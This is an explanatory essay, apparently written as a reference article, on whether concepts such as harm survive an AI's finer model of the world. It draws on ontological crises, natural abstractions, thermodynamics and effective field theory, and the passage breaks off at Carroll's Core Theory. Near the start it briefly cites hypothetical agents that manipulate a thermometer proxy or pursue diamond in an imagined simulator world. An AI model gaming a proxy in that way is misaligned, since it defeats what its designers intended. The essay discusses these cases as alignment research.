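# Do human-scale concepts survive a finer model of the world? The argument from coarse-graining and effective theories

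## What does the argument from physics claim about human concepts?

The argument from physics is that everyday human concepts such as tree, person and harm would stay usable in a machine's model of the world, however much more detailed than a person's that model became. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer this from the fact that physicists kept thermodynamics, the theory of heat and temperature, after they learned that gases consist of molecules.

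Whoever gives an artificial agent a goal has to state it in some ontology, the set of things and variables a model uses to describe the world. An agent that learns may later adopt a finer ontology in which the goal's terms do not appear. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a given temperature. It starts with classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and its model may not mention them at all. The agent can still make forecasts, but it no longer has a rule for which states to prefer. One solution is to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about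 the region itself, and a thermometer reading is only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), describes a stranger case. An agent's goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and they allow it only hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what its camera shows. So the agent tries to make diamond in the imagined world outside that computer and ignores the carbon in front of it. A person would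 expect it to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and carry on, but Arbital lists how to get an agent to do this as an open problem.

A realistic agent would model the world at several levels, with wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. It could lose track of its goal's terms without any new physics, just by finding a more efficient way to represent diamond. If the argument from physics is right, though, the old terms will usually still be recoverable from the new model, and most such crises will be shallow.

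### An ice cube at two levels of description

A 20-gram ice cube floats in a glass of water, with everything in the glass at 0 °C. A *microstate* is a complete description at the finest level being considered, which here means the position and velocity of every molecule. The ice alone contains about 7 × 10²³ molecules, and each needs six numbers. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that a coarser description treats as one, such as all the molecular arrangements in which the glass holds 20 grams of ice at 0 °C. A *coarse-graining* is the rule that assigns each microstate to a macrostate and so discards detail. Here it keeps the mass of the ice and the temperature but not which molecule is where.

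The mass of the ice *supervenes* on the molecules, meaning that the amount of ice in the glass can't change unless something about the molecules does. Many different arrangements of molecules give the same 20 grams, which philosophers call multiple realisability. Supervenience is an easy condition to satisfy. Daniel Filan, interviewing the alignment researcher John Wentworth for AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, mentioned an object that philosophers sometimes discuss, made up of a random bit of Jupiter, a random bit of Mars and a random bit of your hat. That object also supervenes on its molecules, but it doesn't help predict anything.

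The ice also has an *effective theory*, a theory that uses only the variables relevant at some scale and is accurate within a stated range. Melting one gram of ice takes about 334 joules. If the room supplies heat to the glass at a rate *P*, a mass *m* of ice melts in a time

*t* = 334 *m* / *P*

with *m* in grams and *P* in joules per second. At 5 joules per second the cube lasts 1,336 seconds, a little over 22 minutes. None of the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ molecular numbers enters the calculation.

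An effective theory's *regime of validity* is the range of conditions in which its errors stay small. This formula works for fresh water at ordinary pressure and for lumps of ice large enough to see. Ice with added salt melts below 0 °C, and a piece of ice made of only a few dozen molecules has no sharp melting point. A finer theory can explain why the figure is 334 and where the formula fails, but it does not change the forecast of 22 minutes inside the regime.

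### The argument in five steps

Nobody in this debate seems to have set the inference out in full, but the reasoning comes to this:

1. Good coarse theories survive the discovery of finer ones.
2. They survive because their variables capture what matters at their scale.
3. Human-scale concepts are variables of this kind.
4. So human-scale concepts will continue to support accurate forecasts after a finer model is available. Call this *predictive survival*.
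5. So the human-scale concepts that people use to judge things better or worse, such as harm, welfare and cruelty, will continue to rank outcomes as their users would want. Call this *evaluative survival*.

Step 1 needs support from the history of science and a standard for "good" that does not simply mean "survived", which would make the step true by definition. A reasonable standard is that the theory had a record of accurate forecasts, within some regime, before the finer theory arrived. Even by that standard, the history is messier than Step 1 suggests. Physicists once took heat to be a fluid called caloric. They later abandoned that account of what heat is but kept temperature, a measurable variable, and its relations to other variables.

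The best-known statement of step 1 in writing on AI is the maxim "It all adds up to normality," from Greg Egan's novel *Quarantine*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, took it up in June 2008 in *Living in Many Worlds*, an essay on the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the universe constantly splits into branches. He argued that quantum physics had been producing the ordinary world all along, so learning about it is no reason to build strange philosophies of life on it. The wiki of LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, has an entry on the maxim under the name Egan's law, with a weaker extension to ethics that a moral theory ought to end up explaining why you shouldn't eat babies.

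It is unclear how strong a claim the maxim makes. In *Adding up to normality*, a critic on the same forum distinguishes a strict reading from a weak one. On the strict reading, every true sentence of ordinary language has a true counterpart in the new theory. On the weak reading, the new theory has to predict the observations people have already made. The weak reading is hard to dispute, but it is not enough for the argument, because a theory could predict every sight and sound in an orchard without having any term for "apple". The strict reading would preserve the concept of an apple, but physics has not established anything that strong, and the critic doubts that the idea is even coherent.

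Physics has the most to offer in explaining step 2. Wentworth has worked for several years on one explanation, the natural abstraction hypothesis. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that the information about most systems that is relevant "far away" fits in a summary with many fewer dimensions than the system, that humans use these summaries as their everyday concepts, and that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. His standard example is a box of bouncing balls. A tiny uncertainty about where the balls start grows with every collision, until the starting arrangement no longer helps predict anything later except the quantities that collisions conserve. An observer is left with the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which are the variables of the ideal gas law. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth adds that this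 is a property of the gas, so it should hold equally for a human, an alien or a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any person).

Wentworth gives other, similar examples. A gear contains a vast number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox. The speed of a sled could in principle depend on billions of variables, but experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling about a dozen. In slides for a talk, Wentworth argues that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does. That seems right, though it establishes only that good summaries are common where science has succeeded. "What matters" also depends on what someone wants to predict, since the gear's angle is a poor guide to when the gear will crack.

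Step 3 claims that human concepts are variables of the same kind. This is an empirical claim, and it needs to be checked for each concept. The case is strong for solid objects. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that six numbers fix the position and orientation of a water bottle, with a few more for the lid, although the bottle contains roughly a mole of particles. AISafety.info, a group that writes introductions to AI safety, makes the same point about a wheel, which can be described with a handful of numbers, while an atom-by-atom description would need more than 10²⁶.

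Wentworth also appeals to how children learn words. A baby learns "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, choosing among all the possible ways of sorting one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples would take around 2^1,000,000 examples, so babies must already have a strong sense of what kinds of thing a word is likely to name. This is decent evidence that humans share their concepts with each other, but weaker evidence that every mind in this world would have to form them, because babies also share a brain design. Apples, wheels and bottles are also all physical objects, so these examples do little to show that harm or cruelty has a similarly compact summary. AISafety.info thinks any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, is unlikely to be a natural abstraction, though some parts of human values, and some of the inputs to them, may be.

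Predictive survival in step 4 follows almost directly from steps 1 to 3, provided that the finer model does not come with a change in the world that takes the concept outside its regime of validity. The discovery of quarks did not make the formula for the ice cube any less accurate, but the formula fails if someone uses their new knowledge of chemistry to add salt to the glass.

Step 5 does not follow from step 4 without a further premise. A concept survives predictively if a machine with a much finer model can still use it to make forecasts, as it might use the concept of harm to forecast who will complain, sue or take revenge. To survive evaluatively, the concept must also sort cases as its users would want, including cases that nobody could describe before the finer model arrived. Arbital gives the example of a diamond-making agent that learns about neutrons. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical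 bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so the agent can know all of the chemistry and still have to decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond. Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. If someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition settles whether chimpanzees are people, even if its author didn't intend it to.

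In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (a utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes), Yudkowsky defends a premise that would fill the gap. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair that the universe contains no real warmth, or they could conclude that warmth always was particle motion and go on preferring a warm summer to a cold winter. Yudkowsky recommends the second response, on the default principle that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X. He says this principle is normative, not a discovery of physics. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth and an agent that values particle motion are both consistent, so consistency cannot decide between them. He also grants that some rescues are less straightforward. People who had valued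 the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing would learn that they are two things, and might reasonably change their minds about one of them.

Wentworth relies on steps 2 to 4 of the argument and treats them as empirical and mathematical claims still to be tested. Yudkowsky's maxim covers step 1, and he reaches something like step 5 by a separate, normative route. Neither derives the survival of evaluative concepts from physics alone. The main objection is that agreement on concepts for predicting the outside world, such as electron or temperature, gives little reason to expect agreement on concepts whose boundaries depend on the minds that use them. Most evaluative concepts seem to be of this second kind.

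### Being definable, being in use, and guiding action

People discussing the argument often conflate three claims about a concept such as harm and a machine with a finer model of the world.

The weakest claim is that someone could define the concept in the terms of the finer model. If harm supervenes on physical facts, some set of microstates corresponds to it, so a definition exists in principle. That definition might be too long to write down, or impossible to find. Arbital gives the example of a program that contains an atomically detailed simulation of the world, but whose programmers have no general method for locating the diamonds in it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result about when one model's variables are guaranteed to be recoverable from another's, with the temperature of a gas as a standard example.

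A stronger claim is that a machine with the finer model uses the concept to make its own predictions. Wentworth's claim that many kinds of mind converge on the same summaries is an example. It goes further than step 4, because a concept can support accurate forecasts for anyone who uses it even if a particular machine makes its forecasts another way.

The third claim is that an agent acts on the concept, for example by avoiding harm because it is harm. The argument from physics concerns only the first two claims and doesn't support this one. A poisoner needs an accurate concept of harm as much as a doctor does. Similarly, in AISafety.info's hopeful scenario, niceness is a natural abstraction with a simple representation inside most advanced AI systems, but somebody would still have to find that representation and make niceness the system's goal.

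## Why did thermodynamics survive the discovery of atoms?

Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) had worked out the main laws of thermodynamics by the 1860s, about forty years before experiments on the jittering of suspended particles convinced most remaining sceptics that atoms exist. They assumed very little about what matter is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thermodynamic Asymmetry in Time*, it hardly mattered to the theory whether heat was a motion of particles or a weightless fluid. Clausius favoured particles, but he left this view out of his official statement of the principles because he thought it speculative.

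One reason thermodynamics survived is that its founders had made few claims about what matter is made of, so their successors had few to take back. They did have to weaken the law of increasing entropy. In 1882 Max Planck, who later started quantum theory, concluded that this law was incompatible with atoms. He was right about the conflict, but he expected physicists to give up atoms rather than the law, according to Physics World's *Max Planck the reluctant revolutionary*.

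### Temperature, pressure and entropy before atoms

The pressure of a gas in a cylinder is the force it exerts on each unit of the piston's area. Its temperature is what a thermometer shows once heat has stopped flowing between the thermometer and the gas. This makes the temperature scale depend on the liquid in the thermometer. Thomson removed that dependence by defining temperature through the efficiency of heat engines. He could do this because Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures an engine works between, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else. On Thomson's absolute scale, the best engine between a boiler at *T*₁ and a condenser at *T*₂ turns a fraction 1 − *T*₂/*T*₁ of the heat it takes from the boiler into work, which is 21% for a boiler at 373 kelvin and a condenser at 293.

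Clausius coined the word "entropy" in 1865. When a body absorbs heat in a slow, reversible process, its entropy rises by the heat absorbed divided by the absolute temperature. The 20-gram ice cube absorbs 6,680 joules as it melts at 273 kelvin, so its entropy rises by about 24.5 joules per kelvin. In Clausius's version, the second law of thermodynamics is that the entropy of a thermally isolated system never falls. Experimenters also knew that for a fixed quantity of dilute gas, pressure times volume divided by absolute temperature stays constant, and neither this gas law nor Clausius's account of entropy required the idea of molecules.

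### How the gas law follows from molecular motion

Now put *N* molecules, each of mass *m*, in a cubic box of side *L*. Follow one of them as it bounces between two opposite walls with speed *v*ₓ in that direction. It hits a given wall once every 2*L*/*v*ₓ seconds and delivers momentum 2*mv*ₓ each time, so its average push on the wall is *mv*ₓ²/*L*. Adding up the pushes and dividing by the wall's area gives the pressure *p*. No direction is special, so the average of *v*ₓ² is a third of the average of the full speed squared, and with *V* for the volume of the box

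*pV* = (2/3) *N* × (average kinetic energy of a molecule)

This matches the experimenters' law if the average kinetic energy is (3/2)*kT*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The law is then *pV* = *NkT*.

The argument gets temperature only by matching one formula to another, and it works only for gases. Ludwig Boltzmann found a more general route. He identified the entropy of a macrostate with

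*S* = *k* ln *W*

where *W* is the number of microstates in it. (Positions and velocities vary continuously, so strictly *W* is a volume in the space of all microstates.) Temperature is then a matter of how fast entropy rises as a body gains energy *E* at fixed volume:

1/*T* = d*S*/d*E*

This behaves like temperature. When one joule passes from a large body at 400 kelvin to a large body at 300 kelvin, the hot body's entropy falls by 1/400 of a joule per kelvin and the cold body's rises by 1/300, so the total rises by 1/1200. Dividing by *k* gives 6 × 10¹⁹, so the pair now has *e* to the power 6 × 10¹⁹ times as many microstates available. If all those microstates are equally likely, the joule will almost certainly never return. Between bodies at equal temperatures, moving a little energy either way does not raise the total entropy, so there is no net flow.

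The gas law also comes out of the counting. Doubling the volume doubles the places open to each molecule, so *W* grows as *V*ᴺ. The energy fixes the sum of the squares of 3*N* velocity components, so the typical size of each component grows as √*E*, and *W* grows as *E* to the power 3*N*/2. Therefore

*S* = *Nk* ln *V* + (3/2) *Nk* ln *E* + constant

Differentiating with respect to energy gives *E* = (3/2)*NkT*, the same result as kinetic theory. Thermodynamics already had a corresponding rule for pressure, *p*/*T* = d*S*/d*V* at fixed energy, which gives *pV* = *NkT*. The ice cube's 24.5 joules per kelvin now means that melting multiplies the number of microstates by about 14 for every molecule in the cube.

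### Why a handful of variables is enough

A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, yet thermodynamics needs only two or three numbers to describe the whole litre. Part of the reason, which Wentworth gives for his box of bouncing balls, is that collisions soon leave only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume useful for prediction.

Collisions also even out temperature differences quickly, at least over short distances. A molecule in ordinary air collides several billion times a second, and a warm spot a thousandth of a millimetre across fades in well under a millionth of a second. A warm region a metre across would last for many hours in still air. Predicting the air in a room may therefore require a temperature for each part of the room, but that is still far less information than a description of every molecule.

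The other ingredient is the large number of molecules. If an imaginary region in a room of still air holds *N* molecules on average, the actual count typically differs from *N* by about √*N*, because each molecule in the room is inside or outside the region almost independently of the others. As a fraction of *N*, this difference is √*N*/*N*, or 1/√*N*.

| Region of air | Molecules on average | Typical fluctuation in the count |
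|---|---|---|
| One litre | 2.5 × 10²² | 6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Cube 1 micrometre on a side | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 0.02% |
| Cube 10 nanometres on a side | 25 | 20% |

The density of a litre of air fluctuates by about six parts in a trillion, which no ordinary instrument could detect. In a cube 10 nanometres on a side, it changes by about a fifth from moment to moment, and the gas law holds only on average. A single molecule has no pressure or temperature, as John Wheeler and Kenneth Ford put it in a passage quoted by Hu (2012) in *Emergence*. There is no sharp boundary between the scales where these concepts apply and those where they don't. Someone who can tolerate fluctuations of 1% needs about 10,000 molecules, which in air means a cube about 74 nanometres on a side.

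The claim about mixing has weaker support than the claim about large numbers. A traditional justification is that gases are ergodic, meaning that over a long enough time, the share of time a system spends in each region of its possible states equals that region's share of the total volume. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) lists several systems that obey thermodynamics without being ergodic, including solids, whose molecules stay near fixed positions, and the ideal gas. Molecules in a strictly ideal gas never collide, so each keeps its speed forever. Real air obeys thermodynamics because its collisions are rare enough that the energy formula still holds and frequent enough to mix the molecules. Nobody seems to have a fully general proof that systems must settle down, but in practice it is enough that the few quantities people measure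 settle quickly.

What counts as "quickly" also depends on how long the observer waits. Callender (2001), in *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously*, borrows an example from the physicist Shang-keng Ma. Boiling water in a teacup has a steady temperature and volume for a few seconds. After an hour it has cooled to room temperature and is steady again for a few hours, but over several days it evaporates. Robertson (2020), in *In Search of the Holy Grail*, mentions a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen that appears to be in equilibrium until someone strikes a match. So a short list of variables is enough for a certain span of time and a certain set of disturbances. Whether the world or the observer determines that list is a further question.

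### What physicists had to revise

Thermodynamics first lost the exactness of its second law. Boltzmann had offered an apparent proof from mechanics that entropy always rises. In 1876 Josef Loschmidt objected that Newton's laws work equally well backwards, so reversing the velocity of every molecule in a gas that has just spread through a box would make the gas contract again. Twenty years later Ernst Zermelo added that an isolated gas in a box must, given enough time, return arbitrarily close to its starting state. No quantity that depends only on the state of the molecules can keep rising forever under such laws.

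Probability resolves the conflict, because violations of the second law of thermodynamics are possible but extremely unlikely. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates this with a box of 100 coins. Only one arrangement has every coin showing heads, while about 10²⁹ have an even split. If every coin starts as heads, shaking the box soon produces a mixture. Further shaking could restore the heads, but the chance on any one try is about 1 in 10³⁰. The chance of finding 10²³ gas molecules all in one half of their container is far smaller, about one half to the power 10²³. James Clerk Maxwell made a similar point with his thought experiment about a molecule-sorting demon. In a passage quoted in *Between Being and Becoming* (2013), he also compared the second law to the statement that someone who throws a tumblerful of water into the sea can't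 get the same tumblerful back.

For large objects, this revision changed no forecasts. *The Mathematical Structure of the Second Law of Thermodynamics* is emphatic that nobody has ever found an exception, even a tiny one. The picture is different for 25 molecules in a sealed 10-nanometre cube. The chance that all of them are in the left half is 1 in 34 million, but they rearrange themselves every 20 trillionths of a second or so, which means that it happens roughly once a millisecond. At this scale physicists replace the second law with fluctuation theorems, which give the odds of a fall in entropy. For a broad class of small systems,

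(probability that entropy rises by Δ*S*) / (probability that it falls by Δ*S*) = *e* to the power Δ*S*/*k*

When Δ*S* equals *k*, rises in entropy outnumber equal falls by only 2.7 to 1. At 10*k* the ratio is 22,000 to 1, and for the joule of heat that passed between the two large bodies it is *e* to the power 6 × 10¹⁹. The second law is the limit of the formula when Δ*S*/*k* is very large.

Some physicists tried to keep an exact law by redefining entropy as a property of an imaginary collection of systems. Callender objects that this quantity would keep rising even while the actual gas returned to its starting state, so it could not explain what the gas does. He prefers to weaken the law so that it covers equilibrium states and very long but finite periods of observation. This seems right to me for old theories in general, although what survives is then a modified version.

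The definition of temperature also changed. Temperature can be defined as mean kinetic energy in a dilute gas, but that definition fails for the radiation inside a hot oven, which has the same temperature as the walls. Its photons have no mass and an average energy of about 2.7*kT*, compared with 1.5*kT* for a gas molecule. Temperature is therefore multiply realisable in a stronger sense than the mass of an ice cube is. Different arrangements of the same molecules can share a temperature, and so can systems with no kind of constituent in common. The definition 1/*T* = d*S*/d*E* applies to all of them.

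It also covers negative temperatures, which were unknown in 1860. Suppose each of the 100 coins is a spin, an atomic magnet in a magnetic field, with low energy for heads and higher energy for tails. At the lowest total energy every spin shows heads, so there is only one arrangement. Adding energy increases the number of arrangements until half the spins show tails. After that, more energy reduces the number, until every spin shows tails and there is again only one. In this upper range d*S*/d*E* is negative, and so is the temperature. Edward Purcell and Robert Pound produced such a state in 1951 with the nuclear spins of a lithium fluoride crystal.

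A system at negative temperature is hotter than any body at a positive temperature, in the sense that it gives up energy to that body, because the transfer raises the entropy of both. A gas can't reach a negative temperature, since its molecules have no maximum energy. If temperature were simply mean kinetic energy, a negative value would be meaningless.

The thermodynamic account of melting needed a smaller correction. It describes melting as a sudden jump in certain quantities at an exact temperature. But statistical mechanics, which derives bulk behaviour from molecules and probabilities, yields a true jump only for infinitely many molecules. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes that such transitions cannot be reduced to the molecular theory. Callender replies that the exact jump was always an idealisation. The difference between an exact jump and what happens in the ice cube is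 far too small to affect the 22-minute forecast.

### Why the direction of time needs an extra assumption

A perfectly insulated flask, sealed since early morning, contains warm water and a half-melted ice cube at noon. Nearly all the microstates that fit this description lead to a smaller cube at 12:05. But reversing every velocity in any of these microstates gives another that fits the description equally well, so nearly all of them also came from a smaller cube at 11:55. If we go only by the number of microstates, the ice probably formed by itself out of warm water and reached its greatest size at noon.

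The same reasoning that correctly predicts the future gives a false account of the past, which is worse than giving no account. The usual remedy is what the philosopher David Albert calls the Past Hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. One then counts only the microstates that fit the flask at noon and whose histories lead back to such a beginning. In most of those histories, the cube was larger at 11:55 and was in a freezer before that. Boltzmann, Einstein and Richard Feynman all thought some assumption of this kind was necessary.

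John Earman argues that general relativity gives no well-defined sense in which the early universe had low entropy, and calls the hypothesis that it did "not even false". Eric Winsberg points out that low entropy for the whole universe does not guarantee that one small flask will behave as thermodynamics predicts. We could instead assume only that someone prepared the flask in a low-entropy state, but then it is unclear why the usual probabilities should apply from that moment on. Huw Price thinks the universe's low-entropy beginning itself needs explaining, while Callender thinks initial conditions are not the kind of thing that requires an explanation.

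The second law does not follow from the laws of molecular motion alone. Frigg (2008), in *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, concludes that a strict derivation is impossible and that only a revised version of the law can be recovered. *On the relation between the second law of thermodynamics and classical and quantum mechanics* (2014) goes further and argues that every supposed derivation uses assumptions from outside mechanics. Recovering thermodynamics requires the laws of motion, a rule for weighting microstates, and a fact about how things started. A predictor that knew the laws perfectly would still have to learn how things started from evidence.

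The damage is limited. The derivation of *pV* = *NkT* needs the rule for weighting microstates, but it doesn't distinguish earlier from later, so it doesn't depend on the early universe. Thermodynamics itself predicts the melting correctly, and as *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022) points out, the trouble over time's direction is a problem for the reduction to statistical mechanics.

### The role that temperature kept

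An engineer sizing a boiler could ignore all these revisions. Robertson's account of concepts in physics helps explain why. A padlock and a combination lock have different mechanisms, but both are locks because both do a lock's job. Temperature also has a job, which might be to take the same value in any two bodies in equilibrium with each other. Mean kinetic energy does this job in an ideal gas, and a different quantity can do it in other systems.

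Entropy also has a role in thermodynamics. In a thermally isolated system, it stays constant when someone changes the system slowly enough and rises when they change it quickly. Robertson argues that the Gibbs entropy, which depends on a probability distribution over microstates, fills this role. Others prefer Boltzmann's count of microstates. Physicists have used entropy successfully for about 160 years and still don't agree on its microscopic definition.

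What temperature's role includes is open to argument. Lawrence Sklar objected that mean kinetic energy is a statistical quantity and temperature is not, so they can't be the same thing. Robertson answers that this difference matters only if being non-statistical was part of temperature's role, and that only detailed work on the physics can settle whether it was. Physicists could check this against thermometers and engines, which work just as well with a quantity that fluctuates by a few parts in a trillion. They could therefore give up the exactness, replace the definition, accept that the concept fails for a handful of molecules, and still have good reason to call the result temperature.

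## Why do effective theories hold whatever lies beneath them?

Thermodynamics is a single case, and its founders said unusually little about what matter is made of. For the argument from physics to work, effective theories in general must keep working even when nobody yet knows what the finer theory will be.

It is surprising that any effective theory works in quantum field theory, which treats particles as disturbances in fields. McKenzie (2024) explains why in *No grounds for effective theories*. Fields interact at single points, and by the uncertainty principle, events at a single point can involve arbitrarily high energies. A calculation about slow electrons therefore seems to need physics from energies that nobody has reached. In the 1970s Kenneth Wilson and others worked out why such a calculation needs so little of that physics.

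### Averaging, rescaling and repeating

The renormalisation group is a procedure for finding what a theory looks like at larger and larger scales. It can be applied to a simple system such as a long row of atomic magnets, each pointing up or down. A number *K* measures how strongly neighbouring magnets tend to line up, relative to the disordering effect of heat.

1. Average over the smallest scale. Here that means summing over both directions of every second magnet, which leaves a row with half as many.
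2. Rescale, so that the doubled spacing counts as one unit. The row looks the same as before but has a new coupling, *K*′.
3. Repeat.

For this row the averaging has an exact answer:

tanh *K*′ = (tanh *K*)²

If *K* starts at 1, successive rounds reduce it to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013, so magnets 16 places apart barely influence each other. A stronger coupling takes more rounds to fade, but any finite coupling eventually shrinks towards zero.

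In two or three dimensions, each round also creates couplings between more distant magnets, so physicists have to follow many parameters at once. Near the critical temperature, where the material loses its magnetism, they look for combinations of parameters that change in a simple way. When the length scale grows by a factor *b*, such a combination *u* becomes

*u*′ = *b*ʸ *u*

Physicists call a combination relevant if it grows (*y* > 0) and irrelevant if it shrinks (*y* < 0). In three dimensions this model has only two relevant combinations, which correspond to the distance from the critical temperature (*y* ≈ 1.59) and the external magnetic field (*y* ≈ 2.48). The irrelevant combination that shrinks most slowly has *y* ≈ −0.83. Ten doublings of scale magnify a small temperature offset about 60,000 times and shrink that irrelevant combination by a factor of about 300.

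This explains a coincidence that had puzzled experimenters. As a magnet of this type warms towards its critical temperature *T*c, its magnetisation falls as (*T*c − *T*) to the power 0.33. As a fluid warms towards its own critical temperature, the difference in density between liquid and vapour falls with the same exponent. In both cases, halving the remaining temperature gap reduces the quantity by about 20%. Physicists call this agreement universality. A magnet's atoms are held in a crystal while a fluid's molecules move freely, but these differences belong to the irrelevant combinations.

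Universality covers only some facts about a system. Xenon reaches its critical point at 290 kelvin and water at 647, and no general argument gives those numbers. Crowther's *Decoupling emergence and reduction in physics* describes a similar contrast in the standard theory of superconductors, which ignores most of the interactions between electrons. Many of the theory's predictions are accurate to within several percent, but its prediction for the Josephson effect, a current that flows between two superconductors through a thin barrier, is accurate to within a few parts per million. That prediction depends only on a symmetry that the superconducting state breaks, so any theory with the same broken symmetry would make it.

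### How Fermi's theory forecast its own failure

In 1933 and 1934 Enrico Fermi proposed a theory of radioactive beta decay in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino at a single point. The same kind of interaction describes the decay of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Physicists now know that a particle called the W boson carries the interaction across a tiny distance. Its mass *M*_W is about 80 GeV, where a GeV is a billion electronvolts and roughly the mass of a proton. For a process at energy *E* well below this, the factor that describes the W's effect expands as

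1/(*M*_W² − *E*²) = (1/*M*_W²) × (1 + *E*²/*M*_W² + …)

The first term of the expansion is a constant, which gives Fermi's point interaction, and the next term is the leading correction. Relative to the first term, this correction is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in muon decay, where *E* is about 0.1 GeV, and about 0.25 at 40 GeV. At 80 GeV the expansion is useless.

Fermi didn't know about the W boson, but his theory implies a limit on the energies at which it can hold. Measured decay rates fix its one constant at about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV². The calculated strength of a collision grows as this constant times the energy squared, so the theory's probabilities stop making sense at high enough energies. Hartmann (2001), in *Effective Field Theories, Reductionism and Scientific Explanation*, puts that point at about 300 GeV. A physicist in the 1930s could have estimated this figure from radioactive decays alone.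 It is an upper limit, since the theory actually fails at around the mass of the W.

Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved a general version of this result, the decoupling theorem, in 1975. It applies to renormalisable theories, in which a finite number of parameters can absorb the effects of higher energies. Under certain conditions, a heavy particle affects physics well below its mass only by shifting the values of parameters the low-energy theory already has and by adding corrections that shrink as powers of *E*/*M*. Fermi's constant, for example, is small because the W is heavy, but experimenters could measure it without knowing that.

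McKenzie writes an effective field theory as a familiar set of terms plus an infinite series of corrections. Each correction carries a higher power of *E*/Λ, where *E* is the energy of the process being studied and Λ is the energy at which the theory stops applying. Measurements have limited precision, so only a few of the corrections matter. The method depends on a wide gap between *E* and Λ, and McKenzie mentions turbulence as a case where the scales don't separate cleanly.

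Decoupling also doesn't guarantee that the low-energy theory is right. Fermi's version was symmetric between left and right, but experiments in the 1950s showed that weak decays are not. Richard Feynman, Murray Gell-Mann and others then changed the form of the interaction but kept Fermi's constant and the assumption that the particles interact at a single point.

Some physicists expect a final theory, while others expect a never-ending tower of effective ones (Castellani 2000, *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*), but the corrections to muon decay are the same size in either case.

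### Why few parameters matter at large scales

*Information topology identifies emergent model classes* (2014) points out that the renormalisation group works best for systems that look alike at successive scales, but most of science deals with systems that don't. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) looked for a more general reason why models with few parameters succeed.

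Machta and colleagues used the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the probabilities of an experiment's results change when a model's parameters change slightly. Its eigenvectors are combinations of parameters, and each eigenvalue shows how easily an experimenter can measure that combination from data. If one eigenvalue is 10¹⁰ times smaller than another, an experimenter needs 10¹⁰ times as much data to measure its combination equally well. They call the easily measured combinations "stiff" and the others "sloppy".

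In one model, particles hop along a line. Seven parameters give the chances that a particle stays put or moves up to three sites in either direction, and all seven are set to 1/7. After one step, each parameter is equally easy to measure from the particles' positions. After several steps, some combinations of parameters are much easier to measure than others. The easiest is the rate at which particles appear or vanish, followed by their average drift and then the diffusion constant, which describes how fast they spread. The other four combinations describe finer details of the distribution's shape and become very hard to measure.

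The central limit theorem explains this. Excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution's shape departs from a bell curve, is −1.25 for a single hop in this model and −1.25/*t* after *t* hops. After 100 hops it is −0.0125, so someone who sees only the final positions could hardly distinguish this hopping rule from any other with the same drift and diffusion constant.

The second model was a 64-by-64 grid of up-or-down magnets at its critical temperature, with 13 parameters: the external field and 12 couplings between nearby sites. Machta and colleagues calculated what an observer could learn about these parameters from fewer and fewer of the sites. Two combinations, temperature and field, stayed almost as easy to measure, while the others became harder to measure each time sites were removed. The renormalisation group identifies the same two as relevant.

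Models of radioactive decay, a neural network and a signalling pathway in cells have similar hierarchies. This suggests that few combinations of parameters matter at large scales, even in fields where nobody can derive the coarse theory by averaging. But the evidence comes from a handful of models, and the hierarchy appears only when experiments measure collective behaviour. An observer who could watch single hops would find all seven parameters useful. Machta and colleagues add that many sciences lack the clear gap between scales that made their two physical models tractable.

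The argument from physics also needs a different kind of compression from the one Machta and colleagues studied. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compressing a system's parameters, which belong to the rules it follows, from compressing its states. Machta and colleagues studied parameters, but "tree" and "ice cube" mostly summarise states. A system's parameters can be compressible even when its states are not. For example, the equations for air contain only a few constants, such as viscosity, but a weather forecaster still has to know the wind and temperature at a huge number of places.

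### Could undiscovered physics change everyday life?

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that it almost certainly could not. He claims that everything in everyday life supervenes on what he calls the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity.

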